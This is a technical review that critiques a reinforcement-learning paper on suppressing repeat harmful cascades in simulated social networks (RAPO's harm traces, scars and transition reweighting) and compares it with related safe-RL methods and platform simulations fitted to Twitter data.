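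I suspect the exposure ran without the shield, or with the shield only partly active. RAG would then compare a shielded cascade with an unshielded one, so it would measure caution rather than suppression of a repeat. The area ratio of 0.81 and the return of 0.82 would fit this if reward is roughly proportional to reach, though Hiremath doesn't say what earns reward in the graph. The action-shift distance would help settle this. Hiremath reports that it was near zero for the other unchanged-environment methods but gives no figure for the shield in the main results.

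#### The agent that could read the record

The policy shown the harm record is the most informative control in the experiment. Hiremath gave it the same record that the platform uses and trained it with the same costs, but kept the record from affecting how cascades spread. Comparing this policy with the platform that uses the record separates the effect of having the information from the effect of changing the environment.

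The theorem does not predict this agent's RAG of 0.98. It assumes that the agent starts both phases with identical inputs, but the record is empty at the start of the exposure and not at the start of the replay. A policy could become conservative whenever the record shows past harm, and its RAG would then fall well below 1. Hiremath describes the absence of suppression as predicted, but the corollary explicitly allows for an agent that changes its actions. The score is therefore an empirical finding that this agent, trained this way, made little use of the record.

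There are several possible reasons. The agent has only three options, and choosing the conservative one loses reward. The record for a 250-node graph consists of hundreds of numbers, and the agent would have to learn which of them matter. Most importantly, Hiremath does not say whether training included replays. If every training run started with an empty record, the agent never practiced starting with a full one and had no reason to learn what a full record meant.

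Hiremath could check this by training the agent on complete sequences of exposure, washout and replay. If its RAG then dropped to, say, 0.5, platforms could prevent many repeats by giving recommenders access to incident logs, which is much simpler than changing how posts spread. If RAG stayed near 1, the case for changing the environment would be stronger.

### Small cascades also score 1

None of the three ratios measures total harm. Suppose agent A's cascades peak at 60 nodes in the exposure and 20 in the replay, and agent B's peak at 6 both times. A has the better RAG, 0.33 against B's 1, but B harmed far fewer people. A platform could also improve its RAG by allowing a bigger first cascade.

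The test should therefore report the number of sensitive activations in each phase alongside the ratios. Replay return cannot replace these counts, because it measures reward, and an agent may earn less for reasons unrelated to safety.

A better comparison would also remove the dependence on the exposure. The researcher could run the replay a second time from the same starting point and with the same random draws, but with the platform's record erased, and compare the two replays. Any difference would be due to the record. For a method that ignores the record, the ratio would be exactly 1 in every episode, instead of 1 on average with a lot of noise.

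The replay also uses exactly the same stimulus, so it doesn't test whether the platform treats similar posts sensibly. Replaying a reworded version of the harmful post would show whether the protection carries over, and showing an unrelated, harmless post would reveal whether the platform suppresses too much. Hiremath's replay return would not reveal excessive suppression, because it covers only the stimulus that caused the harm.

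### Cascades that recur on Facebook

Posts on real platforms can spread again after sharing has died down. In *Do Cascades Recur?*, Cheng, Adamic and colleagues (2016) analysed more than 5 billion reshares of images on Facebook during 2014. They grouped near-identical copies of the same image and looked for separate bursts of sharing. Of the popular image memes, 59% had more than one burst, and the second came about a month after the first on average.

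The second burst often did not come from the original upload. Only 18% of individual copies recurred, and the average image in the sample had well over 1,000 copies. A platform that logged harm against one upload would have no record for most of the other copies. Hiremath's stimulus can represent a group of posts, which would include copies if the platform could recognise them.

Unlike the users in Hiremath's graph, Facebook users did not respond the same way each time. Larger first bursts made a repeat more likely, but only up to a point. Cheng and colleagues found evidence that a very large first burst "immunizes" much of the audience, because most of the people who might share the image have already seen it. On such a network, RAG could be well below 1 with no safeguard, and a platform that did nothing would seem to have prevented the repeat. A replay test on real users would need a group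 with no safeguard to measure the natural ratio.

The study excluded images deleted before the analysis, so it omits harmful posts that Facebook had removed. The 59% figure may be too high or too low for those posts. The study also covers only very popular images, and Facebook's ranking system has changed a great deal since 2014.

### Changing what carries over

Erasing the agent's memory and freezing its parameters means that an agent gets no credit for learning from the exposure. An agent that received its first harm report at step 58 and stayed cautious from then on would start the replay as if nothing had happened. This is the right design for testing a platform, but researchers who want to test the agent have to let something else carry over:

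| Variant | Carried over from exposure to replay | What a smaller replay cascade would indicate |
|---|---|---|
| Hiremath's test | Platform's record | The platform limits repeats |
| Agent remembers | Agent's memory | The agent uses its own experience |
| Agent keeps learning | Updated parameters | Training on the exposure taught the agent to avoid the harm |
| Everything persists | All of the above | The whole system limits repeats, for reasons the test cannot separate |

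The result depends on when the test is scored as well as on what carries over. *When Is an Agent Evaluation Over?* (2026) describes a test that replays a fixed list of tool calls to a local service, which applies each change after a delay of up to a quarter of a second. The researchers vary only when they score the delayed change and whether the service's state is shared between runs, isolated or reset. Hiremath's ratios count activations as they happen, so late reports do not affect them. A platform with only the reports would need to keep counting for 50 steps after the replay to include the harm from the replay's last tenth.

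#### Keeping the agent's memory

*Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a training method, RL², that already works this way. The parameters stay fixed during testing, while a recurrent network's hidden state carries over between episodes and resets only when the agent moves to a new environment. In Hiremath's protocol, the exposure and the replay would be two episodes in the same environment.

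For this test, Hiremath's recurrent agent would need a longer memory and training on pairs of runs. Its 50-observation window is shorter than the 200-step washout, so even if its memory were no longer erased, nothing from the exposure would be left in it.

*Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Moeini, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to safety. The agent has fixed parameters and receives a cost budget δ and a history of its past states, actions, rewards and costs, including those from earlier episodes. The goal is to maximize total reward across the test episodes while keeping the expected cost of each episode at or below δ.

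This is an absolute standard, and it can conflict with RAG. With a budget of 25, an agent with costs of 40 in the exposure and 20 in the replay has a cost ratio of 0.5 but fails because its exposure cost exceeds the budget. An agent with a cost of 20 in both has a ratio of 1 and passes.

In training, Moeini and colleagues penalise only the episodes that exceed the budget, so a low-cost episode can't offset a high-cost one. They raise the penalty weight according to the worst episode. On simulated navigation and running tasks, the agent's reward rose and its cost fell as its history grew, and it took more risks when it had a larger budget. However, costs in these tasks arrive immediately, and no harm spreads from one place to another.

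#### Adjusting caution between episodes

Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, examine an earlier method that trains a network to imitate the learning histories of a safe algorithm. In previous tests it had adapted badly. Its return stayed below zero in every episode on two running tasks, and it rarely reached the goal in a driving task. Their new version adds a penalty weight λ that changes during the test itself:

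λₖ₊₁ = λₖ + η(Gₖ − B)/B_max,

where Gₖ is the cost of episode k, B the budget, B_max the largest budget for that task and η a step size. They keep λ between zero and a maximum. The network's parameters don't change. Instead, the method multiplies each action's probability by exp(−λĉ), where ĉ is the predicted immediate cost of the action, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1.

Suppose the aggressive, moderate and conservative options have probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and predicted costs of 2, 1 and 0. At λ = 1, the probabilities become 0.18, 0.29 and 0.53. The aggressive option drops from the most likely to the least likely without any retraining.

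In tests with three random seeds, the new version had a lower average cost per episode than the unadjusted method on all five tasks, but it ended with less reward on four of them.

The adjustment would probably fail in Hiremath's graph. The harm signal there reflects activations from 50 steps earlier, so the predicted immediate cost would be the same for every option. The adjustment would then multiply every option's probability by the same number, and rescaling would cancel the change. Even if λ rose to its maximum after a harmful exposure, the agent would behave exactly as before. The method would have to predict costs at least 50 steps ahead to work there, but Kwon and colleagues acknowledge that their predictor covers only the next step.

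One replay is not enough to test such an agent. Episodes with little harm lower λ, so a cautious replay would reduce it again, and the harm might return in the third or fourth run. A researcher should repeat the washout and replay several times and check whether the cascades start growing again.

#### Letting the agent keep learning

In *Autonomous Reinforcement Learning*, Sharma, Xu and colleagues (2021) distinguish two ways to evaluate a learning agent. Deployed evaluation measures how well the current policy performs from a fresh start, with no learning during the test. Continuing evaluation measures the average reward over the agent's whole life, including its mistakes while learning. For a cleaning robot, the deployed score is how well it cleans a messy house, and the continuing score is how clean the house has been all along. Sharma and colleagues note that an algorithm can typically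 optimise only one of the two.

Hiremath's protocol is a deployed evaluation. A continuing evaluation would count every sensitive activation from the start of the exposure, so it would penalise an agent that avoided the second cascade only because it had learned from a disastrous first one. That count is more relevant for a platform that learns from live users.

Continued learning can also make replays worse. Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2016), in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, studied deep Q-networks, which learn from a store of recent experience. Once such an agent reliably avoids catastrophic states, examples of them disappear from the store. The network gradually forgets to avoid those states, and the agent returns to them. Even on simple tasks, their agents kept returning to catastrophic states for as long as they were learning. A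 large penalty did not help, because the agent forgets it along with the examples.

Their remedy is a separate network that predicts whether a catastrophe is likely within a set number of steps. It trains on equal numbers of dangerous and safe states and keeps the dangerous ones permanently, so its warnings do not fade. On the simple tasks, the agents learned to avoid catastrophes indefinitely. This does for the agent roughly what a lasting harm record does for a platform. In Hiremath's graph, the prediction window would have to be longer than 50 steps, because otherwise all the stored states would come after the activation that caused the harm.

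The algorithms in Lipton and colleagues' experiments are old, but any agent that trains mainly on recent data can forget in this way. A frozen-policy test cannot detect this forgetting, so the researcher would have to let training continue through the washout and repeat the test with washouts of different lengths. If RAG rises with the length of the washout, the agent is forgetting.

Hiremath's settings would need to change for this. The agent trains on batches of 2,048 steps, and the whole test takes 1,200 steps. If each batch comes from a single run, the agent would finish the replay before its first parameter update, so letting it learn would give the same result as freezing it.

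## Storing past harm in the environment

An agent with no memory between runs will repeat a harmful choice. Hiremath's Regret-Aware Policy Optimization (RAPO) addresses this by storing the memory in the platform, which records where harm happened and makes later cascades less likely to enter those places. The agent still chooses how to start a cascade, but the same choice has different effects depending on what happened before.

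### The trace and the scar

The platform keeps two numbers for each node. The harm trace G rises with each new harm report and fades between reports. With the settings from the experiments, it follows

Gₜ₊₁ = 0.9 Gₜ + 0.5 × (the node's share of the harm signal).

The scar H grows only while the trace is above a threshold of 0.3:

Hₜ₊₁ = Hₜ + 0.05 × max(0, Gₜ − 0.3).

When ten or fewer sensitive nodes are active, each one's share of the signal is 0.1, so a single report adds 0.05 to its trace, well below the threshold for a scar. If reports arrive at every step, the trace climbs towards 0.5 and passes the threshold at the ninth step. From then on the scar grows by up to 0.01 per step, and the rule never reduces it.

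The trace is effectively gone by the time the replay begins, because a trace of 0.5 shrinks to less than a ten-millionth in the 150 steps after the last report from the exposure. New reports start only 50 steps into the replay, so any protection before then comes from the scars.

### Changing where a cascade goes next

RAPO uses the record to reweight transitions, a step Hiremath calls deformation. Each possible destination x′ gets a weight

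ψ(x′) = exp(−w_G G − w_H H),

where G and H are the destination's trace and scar, and w_G = 1 and w_H = 2. The weight can't exceed 1 or fall below a floor, ψ_min, which stops the platform from closing off a place completely. The new probability of moving to x′ is

P(x′) = P₀(x′)ψ(x′) / Z,

where P₀ is the original probability and Z is the sum of P₀ψ over all destinations. Dividing by Z makes the probabilities add up to 1 again, so the rule is "mass-preserving".

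Suppose a system can move to three places with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the third has a scar of 0.5 and no trace. The third probability is multiplied by a weight of exp(−1), or about 0.37. After rescaling, the probabilities are about 0.57, 0.34 and 0.08.

The same form appears in an older branch of control theory, which *Goal Kernel Planning* (2020) summarises as background to its own planning method. There a controller may alter the transition probabilities directly, but each change carries a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the new distribution is from the original. The optimal choice is to multiply each original probability by exp(−v), where v is the expected future cost from that destination, and rescale.

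In the example, the scar acts as a penalty of 1 for entering the third place. Counting both this penalty and the change to the system, leaving the probabilities alone gives an average total of 0.2, blocking the third place entirely gives 0.22, and reweighting gives 0.14. Reweighting is therefore the best compromise.

RAPO differs from this theory in that the value v covers everything that may happen after a destination is reached, whereas the trace and scar cover only the destination itself. An unharmed node therefore keeps its full weight even if nearly all its links lead into a scarred community.

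### The bound on harmful odds

Hiremath proves a lemma about how much the reweighting helps. Let p₀ be the original probability that the next step enters a harmful place and p the probability after reweighting. If every harmful destination has a scar of at least h₁ and every other destination has a scar of at most h₀, then

p/(1 − p) ≤ exp(−w_H(h₁ − h₀)) × p₀/(1 − p₀).

The proof is short:

1. Reweighting multiplies the probability of each harmful destination by at most exp(−w_H h₁).
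2. It multiplies the probability of each other destination by at least exp(−w_H h₀).
3. Both are divided by the same Z, which cancels when one is divided by the other.

With a scar gap of 0.5 and w_H = 2, the odds of entering a harmful place fall to at most 37% of what they were. This reduction applies at every step, so it compounds when a cascade must enter harmful places several times in a row.

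The lemma leaves out the floor ψ_min, which the method uses. Hiremath never gives its value, but if it were 0.1, the odds could never fall below a tenth of their original value, and a scar would have no further effect after reaching 1.15. A second lemma concludes that the probability of staying out of harmful places approaches 1 as the scar gap grows, but the floor prevents this. If the original probability of staying out is one half and ψ_min is 0.1, it can't rise above 91%.

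The proof also assumes that safe and harmful destinations have the same trace. If the safe destinations had a trace of 0.5 and the harmful ones had none, the odds could be 1.65 times the bound. This makes no difference at the start of a replay, when all the traces have faded. A more serious limit is that h₁ is the smallest scar on any harmful destination. If even one of a node's sensitive neighbours is unscarred, h₁ is zero and the lemma gives no guarantee. The first cascade seldom reaches the whole sensitive region, so a second cascade that enters by another route may encounter no scars.

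### Training the agent

The agent trains for two million steps in the reweighted environment. Its objective is the usual reward minus two penalties, one on the total trace across the network and one on new scarring, each with its own Lagrange multiplier. The scarring penalty covers only growth, so it does not keep penalizing the agent for old harm. The printed objective contains no constraint threshold, so it is unclear how much harm training allows.

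According to the paper's introduction, agents act on the same observable inputs as before. In training, however, the policy also receives the trace and scar of every node. The replay cascade could therefore be smaller because the agent reads the record and becomes cautious, rather than because of the reweighting. Hiremath tests for this by switching off the reweighting only during the replay, leaving the trained policy and the record unchanged.

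### Results

| Version | RAG | Area ratio | Sensitive-mass ratio | Replay return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAPO | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.82 |
| RAPO, reweighting off during replay | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.82 |

These are averages over the same 250-node graphs on which the other methods had a RAG of about 1, except the shield, which had 0.78. Switching off the reweighting removes almost 90% of RAPO's advantage over the policy that could only read the record. This is good evidence that the reweighting causes the suppression inside the simulator. The remaining gap, from 0.91 to about 1, is within the noise, though a slightly more cautious agent could also explain it.

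Under RAPO, the measured odds of entering harmful places averaged 0.41 times their original value, while without reweighting they stayed close to their original value. Hiremath also reports a correlation of 0.87 between this odds ratio and RAG across runs. If those runs include several methods, the correlation adds little evidence, because one cluster of runs near 1 on both measures and another near 0.4 would produce a high correlation even if the measures were unrelated within each cluster.

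#### What does the return measure?

The two versions have the same return, which is hard to explain. With reweighting off, the replay's total reach is about 2.6 times as large, so if reward were proportional to reach, the return should have risen by a similar factor. The closeness of the shield's area ratio (0.81) to its return (0.82) is therefore probably a coincidence.

The paper never defines the task reward for the graph experiments. The reward may depend mainly on the agent's choice among the aggressive, moderate and conservative options. If so, a frozen policy would make similar choices with and without reweighting, and would earn a similar reward. The reported 82% of the return that RAPO retains would then indicate how boldly the agent acts, but almost nothing about how many users its posts reach.

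Switching the reweighting off also recovers none of the lost 18%, which conflicts with Hiremath's claim that the reweighting caused the loss. Hiremath bases this claim on the policy that read the record without reweighting, which kept 96%. A likelier cause is that training in a reweighted environment produced a different policy.

### Large outbreaks leave no scar

The published settings have a consequence that the paper does not discuss. If n sensitive nodes stay active, the trace on each one settles where its gain per step equals its loss:

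0.1 G = 0.5 × min(0.1, 1/n), so G = min(0.5, 5/n).

With 17 or more nodes active, the trace settles at 0.29 or less, so it never reaches the threshold of 0.3 and no scar forms. The values in the table are for nodes that stay active throughout the 500-step exposure, and they leave out the floor on the weight.

| Sensitive nodes active | Trace settles at | Scar when the replay starts | Weight as a destination |
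|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.50 | 4.8 | below 0.001 |
| 12 | 0.42 | 2.8 | 0.004 |
| 14 | 0.36 | 1.3 | 0.07 |
| 16 | 0.31 | 0.3 | 0.56 |
| 17 | 0.29 | 0 | 1 |
| 60 | 0.08 | 0 | 1 |

The platform keeps an almost perfect record of a small outbreak but loses the record of a large one, because the signal is capped and blame is divided equally. The first few nodes in a large cascade may pick up a scar while it is still small, but 20 steps of reports at the full rate would leave a scar of only 0.05, which lowers a node's weight by about 10%.

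The training penalty has the same flaw. New scarring across the region totals 0.1 per step with ten nodes active, 0.07 with twelve and nothing with 17. An agent trained with that penalty would be better off with the larger outbreak. The penalty on total trace does not correct this, because it stops rising at ten nodes.

RAPO scored 0.33, with a standard deviation of only 0.08. The branching factor gives an estimate of roughly 60 nodes for a cascade that takes off on a 250-node graph. If a fifth of them are sensitive, the cascade reaches twelve sensitive nodes, which is inside the range where scars form but near its boundary. Some graphs should therefore have fallen outside the range and scored about 1, which would have made the scores vary more. Cascades in the experiment were probably smaller than the estimate, or the settings were different.

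According to the abstract, RAPO consistently suppresses replay on graphs of 50 to 1,000 nodes. Cascades of the same proportions on a 1,000-node graph would activate about 48 sensitive nodes, and no scar would form. The claim could still be true because Hiremath rescales the link probabilities to make cascades comparable across graph sizes. If "comparable" means that cascades reach the same number of nodes, the larger graphs would also stay under the limit, but the cascades would cover only a small fraction of the network, making the problem much easier.

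One simple repair is to add the same amount to every affected node's trace, however many nodes there are, but the platform would then lose the cap's protection against false reports. Another, which the paper mentions, is to keep one record for the whole community. Because all the blame would go into that record, ten steps of reports from a large outbreak would leave a scar that cut the community's weight to about 0.02, or to the floor if that is higher. Everyone in the community would face the restriction, including people the cascade never reached.

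### Is the suppression local?

Hiremath says that RAPO suppresses only the harmful part of a cascade. As evidence, Hiremath reports that injection rate and "exploration breadth" stay at 78% to 91% of baseline, and that posts still spread outside the sensitive region. Injection rate measures only how often the agent starts posts, so it can stay high even if those posts don't spread.

The published ratios give a more direct answer. Total reach in the replay, summed over time, was 0.36 of its level in the exposure, and sensitive reach was 0.31. If sensitive nodes made up a fifth of the reach in the exposure, the rest must have fallen to

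(0.36 − 0.2 × 0.31) / 0.8 = 0.37.

Reach outside the region fell by 63%, almost as much as inside it, so by this measure RAPO shrank the whole cascade. The result depends little on the assumed share of one fifth, since a share of one half would give 0.41.

#### Rerouting or throttling

A rule that preserves total probability gives the other destinations whatever probability it takes from one, so whether it can shrink a cascade depends on what counts as a destination. The formula doesn't specify this for cascades. It describes a system that moves to one place at a time, whereas an active node in a cascade may activate several neighbours or none.

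Suppose a node has four links, each with the average activation probability of 0.286, and one leads to a node with a weight of 0.37. The platform could shift the probability lost on that link to the other three. Their probabilities would rise to 0.34 and that link's would fall to 0.13, but the expected number of activations would stay at 1.14. The cascade would spread elsewhere and be about as large.

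Alternatively, the platform could treat each link as a separate event with two outcomes, activation and no activation. The scarred link's activation probability again falls to 0.13, but the lost probability goes to "no activation" and the other links don't change. The node now activates 0.99 others on average, so the platform is weakening the cascade even though each event's probabilities still add up to 1.

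Only throttling fits the sharp fall in total reach. Throttling has a large effect in a graph whose branching factor is barely above 1. If a fifth of the nodes had a weight of 0.37, the branching factor would drop from 1.14 to about 1.02, and a cascade that takes off in a large random graph would reach about 3% of the nodes instead of a quarter. Scarring any fifth of the nodes would have the same effect, whether or not anyone there had been harmed. Rerunning the test with the same scars moved to randomly chosen nodes would show how much of RAPO's score comes from placing scars where harm occurred.

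#### Two figures that don't fit

An odds ratio of 0.41 should also reduce the share of activations that are sensitive nodes. If that share was a fifth before the reweighting, it should be about a tenth afterwards, but the share calculated from the published ratios is 17%. Part of the difference may come from the starting nodes, which the stimulus and the agent determine and the reweighting doesn't affect. If many of them are in the sensitive region, they would keep its share high.

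The area ratio is also puzzling. With twelve sensitive nodes active from the start, the scars would be strong enough by about step 150 of the exposure to produce an odds ratio of 0.41. If reach then fell to a third for the remaining 350 steps, the area ratio would be about 0.63. The reported ratio of 0.36 implies that reach hardly fell during the exposure.

Either the reweighting was off in that phase, or nodes stay active once activated, so a scar can prevent new activations but not reverse old ones. The trace rule is also evidence that nodes stay active. If 60 of 250 nodes were active at any time with constant turnover, a typical sensitive node would be active about a quarter of the time, and its trace would average about 0.1. Both calculations count against the guess that nodes switch off, which was based on how much the unprotected systems' scores varied.

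#### Partial deployment

A platform may control only part of what its users see, so Hiremath tried two restricted versions. One reweights only the k most probable destinations, and the other only the sensitive region and a small neighbourhood around it. The paper reports that both still suppress the replay, but the main text gives no scores and no value for k.

Neither version restricts the method much on these graphs. No node has more than five outgoing links, so a k of 5 or more includes every link. The regional version is nearly identical to the full method because the simulator assigns blame only to sensitive nodes. The other nodes have no trace or scar and already have a weight of 1. A harder test would let the platform reweight only some of the sensitive nodes, chosen without knowing which ones the cascade will reach.

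### When the record is wrong or out of date

A scar is tied to a location and contains no information about the post that caused it. After a false rumour scars a community, every later post is less likely to reach its members, including a correction of the rumour or a flood warning. The sensitive region represents the people most at risk, so scars there make those people harder to reach.

TikTok also placed restrictions on potential victims. In December 2019, Köver and Reuter, reporting for the German news site netzpolitik.org, obtained moderation guidelines that told moderators to mark videos by people with disabilities and limit their reach. Queer and fat users were on a list of people whose videos the platform treated as a bullying risk by default, whatever they contained. The company said the rules were meant to protect vulnerable users. TikTok's limits applied to what these users could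 send, while RAPO's scars limit what can reach the potential victims. According to Futurism's *Backfiring Spectacularly*, disability activists objected to placing the restriction on the potential victims.

The TikTok case also shows how a temporary measure can last. A company representative called the policy a short-term solution, but an insider said it was still in force as recently as that September.

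Denrell's *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* gives a general explanation for why wrong records tend to survive. A learner who avoids options that look bad keeps trying the ones it overrates and so corrects those mistakes, but it never finds out which options it underrates. For example, someone who burns a hand on a hot stove and then avoids all stoves never learns that most are cold. Denrell extends the argument to learners who only sample a bad-looking option less often. RAPO's scars are more rigid, because harmless traffic never reduces them. The bias would also affect the people reviewing the scars. If a node's weight is 0.01, they would wait roughly a hundred times as long to collect the same evidence that it is safe. A platform could shorten the wait by deliberately letting some low-risk posts through.

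#### Scars that fade

Hiremath addresses outdated records mainly with a variant that multiplies each scar by a factor δ, between 0.95 and 0.999, at every step. This variant scored a RAG of 0.38, barely worse than permanent scars. The paper does not report which δ produced that score, and scars fade at very different rates across the range. The table shows the largest scar a node could have when the exposure's reports end, and how much of it remains 150 steps later, when the replay starts.

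| δ | Largest scar | Left at the start of the replay | Weight as a destination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.2 | 0.0001 | 1.00 |
| 0.99 | 1.0 | 0.22 | 0.64 |
| 0.999 | 3.8 | 3.3 | 0.001 |

A δ of 0.95 gives no protection when the replay starts, so the reported score must come from a δ near the top of the range. But recovery at 0.999 is very slow. With the largest scar, the node's weight would take more than 4,000 further steps to rise back above 0.9, about 20 times the length of the washout. The test shows that slowly fading scars still work after a short pause, but checking whether they fade in time to help a community whose circumstances have changed would require a much longer pause followed by a harmless stimulus.

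#### Other safeguards

The threshold on the trace is the easiest safeguard to check from the settings, and it handles random errors well. False reports that reach a node at random steps, even at the full rate, must arrive at more than 60% of steps to keep its trace above 0.3 on average. Persistent errors pass the threshold easily. A group that reports the same innocent community at every step for 60 steps would leave a scar of about 0.4 and cut the community's weight to less than half. The threshold also keeps large outbreaks from being recorded, because it filters out small amounts of blame whether they are small because the blame is false or because many nodes share it.

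Hiremath also recommends that companies in real deployments check harm signals for demographic and topical bias, log which regions receive blame, let people review and reverse restrictions, and set time limits on them. He acknowledges that persistent restrictions could serve censorship and that biased signals could lead to discrimination. These precautions are sensible, but the experiments do not test them, and they depend on the company's willingness to act. An audit log would help a company that had scarred a community by mistake, but it would do little to protect users from a company that wanted to silence them.

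### Unverified results

The bibliographic site csauthors.net, on its page for *Prakul Sunil Hiremath*, lists the RAPO paper only as an April 2026 preprint. The preprint shows signs of haste. One reference is a placeholder with a note to verify the authors, title and venue before submission. The text also refers to an appendix for the shield's tuning, the scores of the restricted versions and the results of the ordinary Lagrangian agent, but the paper ends at its references.

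Hiremath's paper appears to have no public code, later version or independent replication. A GitHub repository called *RAPO* (2026) is for an unrelated method, Risk-Aware Preference Optimization, which trains language models to reason about harmful requests. Anyone repeating the experiments would have to guess the task reward, the discount factor, the floor on the weights, the scaling of the link probabilities and whether nodes switch off.

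## Simulations fitted to platform data

Hiremath drew his link probabilities at random and chose the harm delay himself. Other researchers use records of real users, either to estimate the parameters of a spreading rule or to train language models to behave like those users. These records determine only part of each simulation. The researchers assume the rest, and several of the results below come mainly from those assumptions.

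### Estimating link probabilities from tweets

Wang and colleagues, whose testbed uses public Twitter data on COVID-19 and mpox, let each link have a different probability for each topic, since someone who passes on vaccine news may ignore travel rules. They sorted the tweets automatically into 28 COVID-19 topics and 9 mpox topics. The probability that user u activates user v on topic k is

p_uv(k) = σ(θ·f_uv + b_k + r_u + r_v),

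where σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The features f_uv describe the pair, such as how often they have interacted and how many followers they share, and θ holds the weights of those features. The term b_k is higher for topics that spread easily, and r_u and r_v allow for unusually active or popular users. A tweet can belong to several topics. If it is 70% about vaccines and 30% about travel, and the link's probabilities are 0.04 and 0.01, the tweet crosses the link with probability 0.031.

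To fit these numbers, Wang and colleagues searched the logs for cases in which v acted soon after u, and compared them with similar cases in which v did nothing. The timing alone does not prove that u influenced v. Two people who follow the same news may react to the same announcement an hour apart, and Twitter's data attribute a retweet to the original author even when the user saw the post through a friend. If a model counts such cases as spread, slowing a link will reduce activity in the simulation even where it would not on Twitter.

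Failed activations far outnumber successful ones, so researchers usually train on only a sample of the failures, which inflates the fitted probabilities. If the true probability is 1% and the sample keeps one failure in ten, the fitted probability is about 9%, and a user with 20 followers seems to activate 1.8 of them instead of 0.2. Wang and colleagues recalibrate their probabilities on later data, which corrects this error only if those data contain failures at their natural rate. The article does not specify whether they do.

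The best protection against such errors is to simulate cascades on data the model has not seen and compare their sizes and depths with the real ones. Wang and colleagues describe this check but report no result from it. They also describe a "branching proxy" that should stay below 1 in realistic conditions. The proxy is the average of the link probabilities, so it can never exceed 1. To find the branching factor, they would have to multiply it by the number of links per user. With an average probability of 0.05 and 40 links per user, each active user activates two others on average, so the cascade can grow large even though the proxy is far below 1.

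### What the posts do to people's moods

The harm in this testbed is a fall in mood, measured from −1 to 1. Wang and colleagues estimated how much each user's mood falls after exposure to negative posts, including effects that appear two or three time windows later. The simulation then uses a simpler rule:

new mood = old mood − s × (negative posts seen) + ξ × (corrective or varied posts seen) + noise,

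where s is the user's estimated sensitivity. The later effects have disappeared. If a negative post lowers a user's mood by 0.02 in the next window and by a further 0.01 in the one after, five such posts cost 0.15 according to the logs and 0.10 in the simulation. A testbed whose harm always arrives at the next step also cannot show whether a controller copes with delay.

The article explains how the researchers estimated s but gives no estimate of ξ from data. Corrective posts improve mood because the rule gives them a positive sign. Apart from noise, nothing else raises mood, so a simulated user who reads bad news in the first week and nothing afterwards stays unhappy permanently. Kasirzadeh and Evans assumed almost the opposite in their simulated news feed, where posts from the opposing side make people's views more extreme. A platform that mixed in counterpoints would do well in one testbed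 and badly in the other, and neither set of logs was used to test which assumption is right.

Estimating s also requires a record of what each user saw. Public Twitter datasets normally contain what people posted, and the article doesn't explain how it reconstructed what they saw. People who read a lot but post little would barely appear in such data, although a post may hurt them as much as anyone else.

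### Friction and balance

The platform in this testbed has two controls, friction and balance, each set between 0 and 1. Friction multiplies the probability that a post crosses a link by 1 − ηλ, where λ is the friction setting and η is a small constant, and imposes a minimum wait before a user sees the same topic again. Balance makes the feed more likely to show corrective or varied posts that already exist on the platform.

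Wang and colleagues divided the users into groups by community, readiness to engage and sensitivity, and gave each group its own controller. They trained the controllers with a multi-agent form of PPO, in which one critic receives the state of the whole network during training, but each controller receives only a summary of its own group. Budgets cap the total friction and balance at each step, another limit prevents abrupt changes in the settings, and average engagement must stay above a floor.

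The controllers are meant to reduce three quantities. Peak risk is the highest share of negative impressions at any step. Area above threshold is the total amount by which that share exceeds a fixed threshold, summed over all steps. For example, a share of 0.3 for four steps against a threshold of 0.2 gives 0.4. Polarisation is the distance between the distribution of moods and a neutral one.

| Policy | Peak risk | Area above threshold | Polarisation |
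|---|---|---|---|
| Friction and balance | 0.237 | 1.08 | 0.25 |
| Removing top users | 0.283 | 1.84 | 0.78 |
| Uniform down-ranking of negative topics | 0.418 | 3.67 | 0.81 |

Wang and colleagues also trained controllers that used only one of the two controls. With friction alone, risk fell below the threshold after 13 steps, compared with 11 with both controls, but polarisation was 0.75. With balance alone, risk took 15 steps to fall below the threshold, and polarisation was 0.30. They conclude that friction contains the spread and balance reduces emotional polarisation.

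The conclusion about friction is plausible, since lowering link probabilities shrinks an independent cascade whatever the posts are about. The conclusion about balance mostly follows from the mood rule. Removing users and slowing posts can only prevent mood from falling, whereas balance can raise it, so only policies with balance could score well on this measure. "Polarisation" is also a misleading name for the measure. If everyone became equally miserable, the score would be high because the distribution would be far from neutral, even if users didn't disagree.

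#### Were the comparisons fair?

The rival policies may have been set too weakly. For down-ranking, Wang and colleagues multiply the link probabilities of negative topics by a factor ρ between 0 and 1 and pick the largest ρ that keeps engagement above the floor. A larger ρ means less down-ranking, and the weakest setting is the most likely to meet the floor. For removing users, they pick the smallest number of removals that meets the floor, from a range that starts at zero. Taken literally, both rules lead to a policy close to doing nothing. The two policies would then have scored about the same, but they didn't, so the researchers probably did something different for at least one of them. A fair comparison would use each rival's strongest setting that still meets the floor.

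The article also describes the loss of engagement as modest but gives no figure for it in the results. The controllers' advantage may shrink on new data. During training, peak risk on the validation data started at about 0.30 and apparently fell by more than half, though the printed sentence breaks off after "50". On the later test data it was 0.237. These numbers come from the simulator even when the starting posts come from logs, because no real user ever saw a feed with friction or balance.

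Wang and colleagues present the controls as a way to reduce harm without inspecting content. But a person or a classifier would still have to read the posts, because the platform needs to know which ones share a topic so it can space them out, and which ones are corrective so it can promote them.

### Training language models to act like users

A language model can respond to the text of a post, unlike a formula for mood or sharing, which has only a few parameters to fit. *PolicySim* (2026) trains a small language model, Qwen2.5-3B, on TwiBot-20, a collection of 33.5 million tweets from 2020. The researchers kept accounts that were not bots and had an interest in politics, and used a language model to write a profile of each user's likely identity, interests, posting style and habits.

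Supervised fine-tuning first teaches the model to reproduce what a user did, such as retweeting with a comment, given a topic and that user's profile. Direct preference optimisation then teaches it to prefer the user's real response to different responses that the untrained model produced. In the simulation, each user keeps a memory of earlier posts and can tweet, reply, retweet, like, dislike, follow, unfollow or do nothing.

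#### Do the simulated users behave like real ones?

The researchers compared individual users first:

| Measure | Untrained model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the user's real posts (0 to 100) | 48.3 | 58.1 |
| Chose the action the user took | 60.6% | 65.6% |
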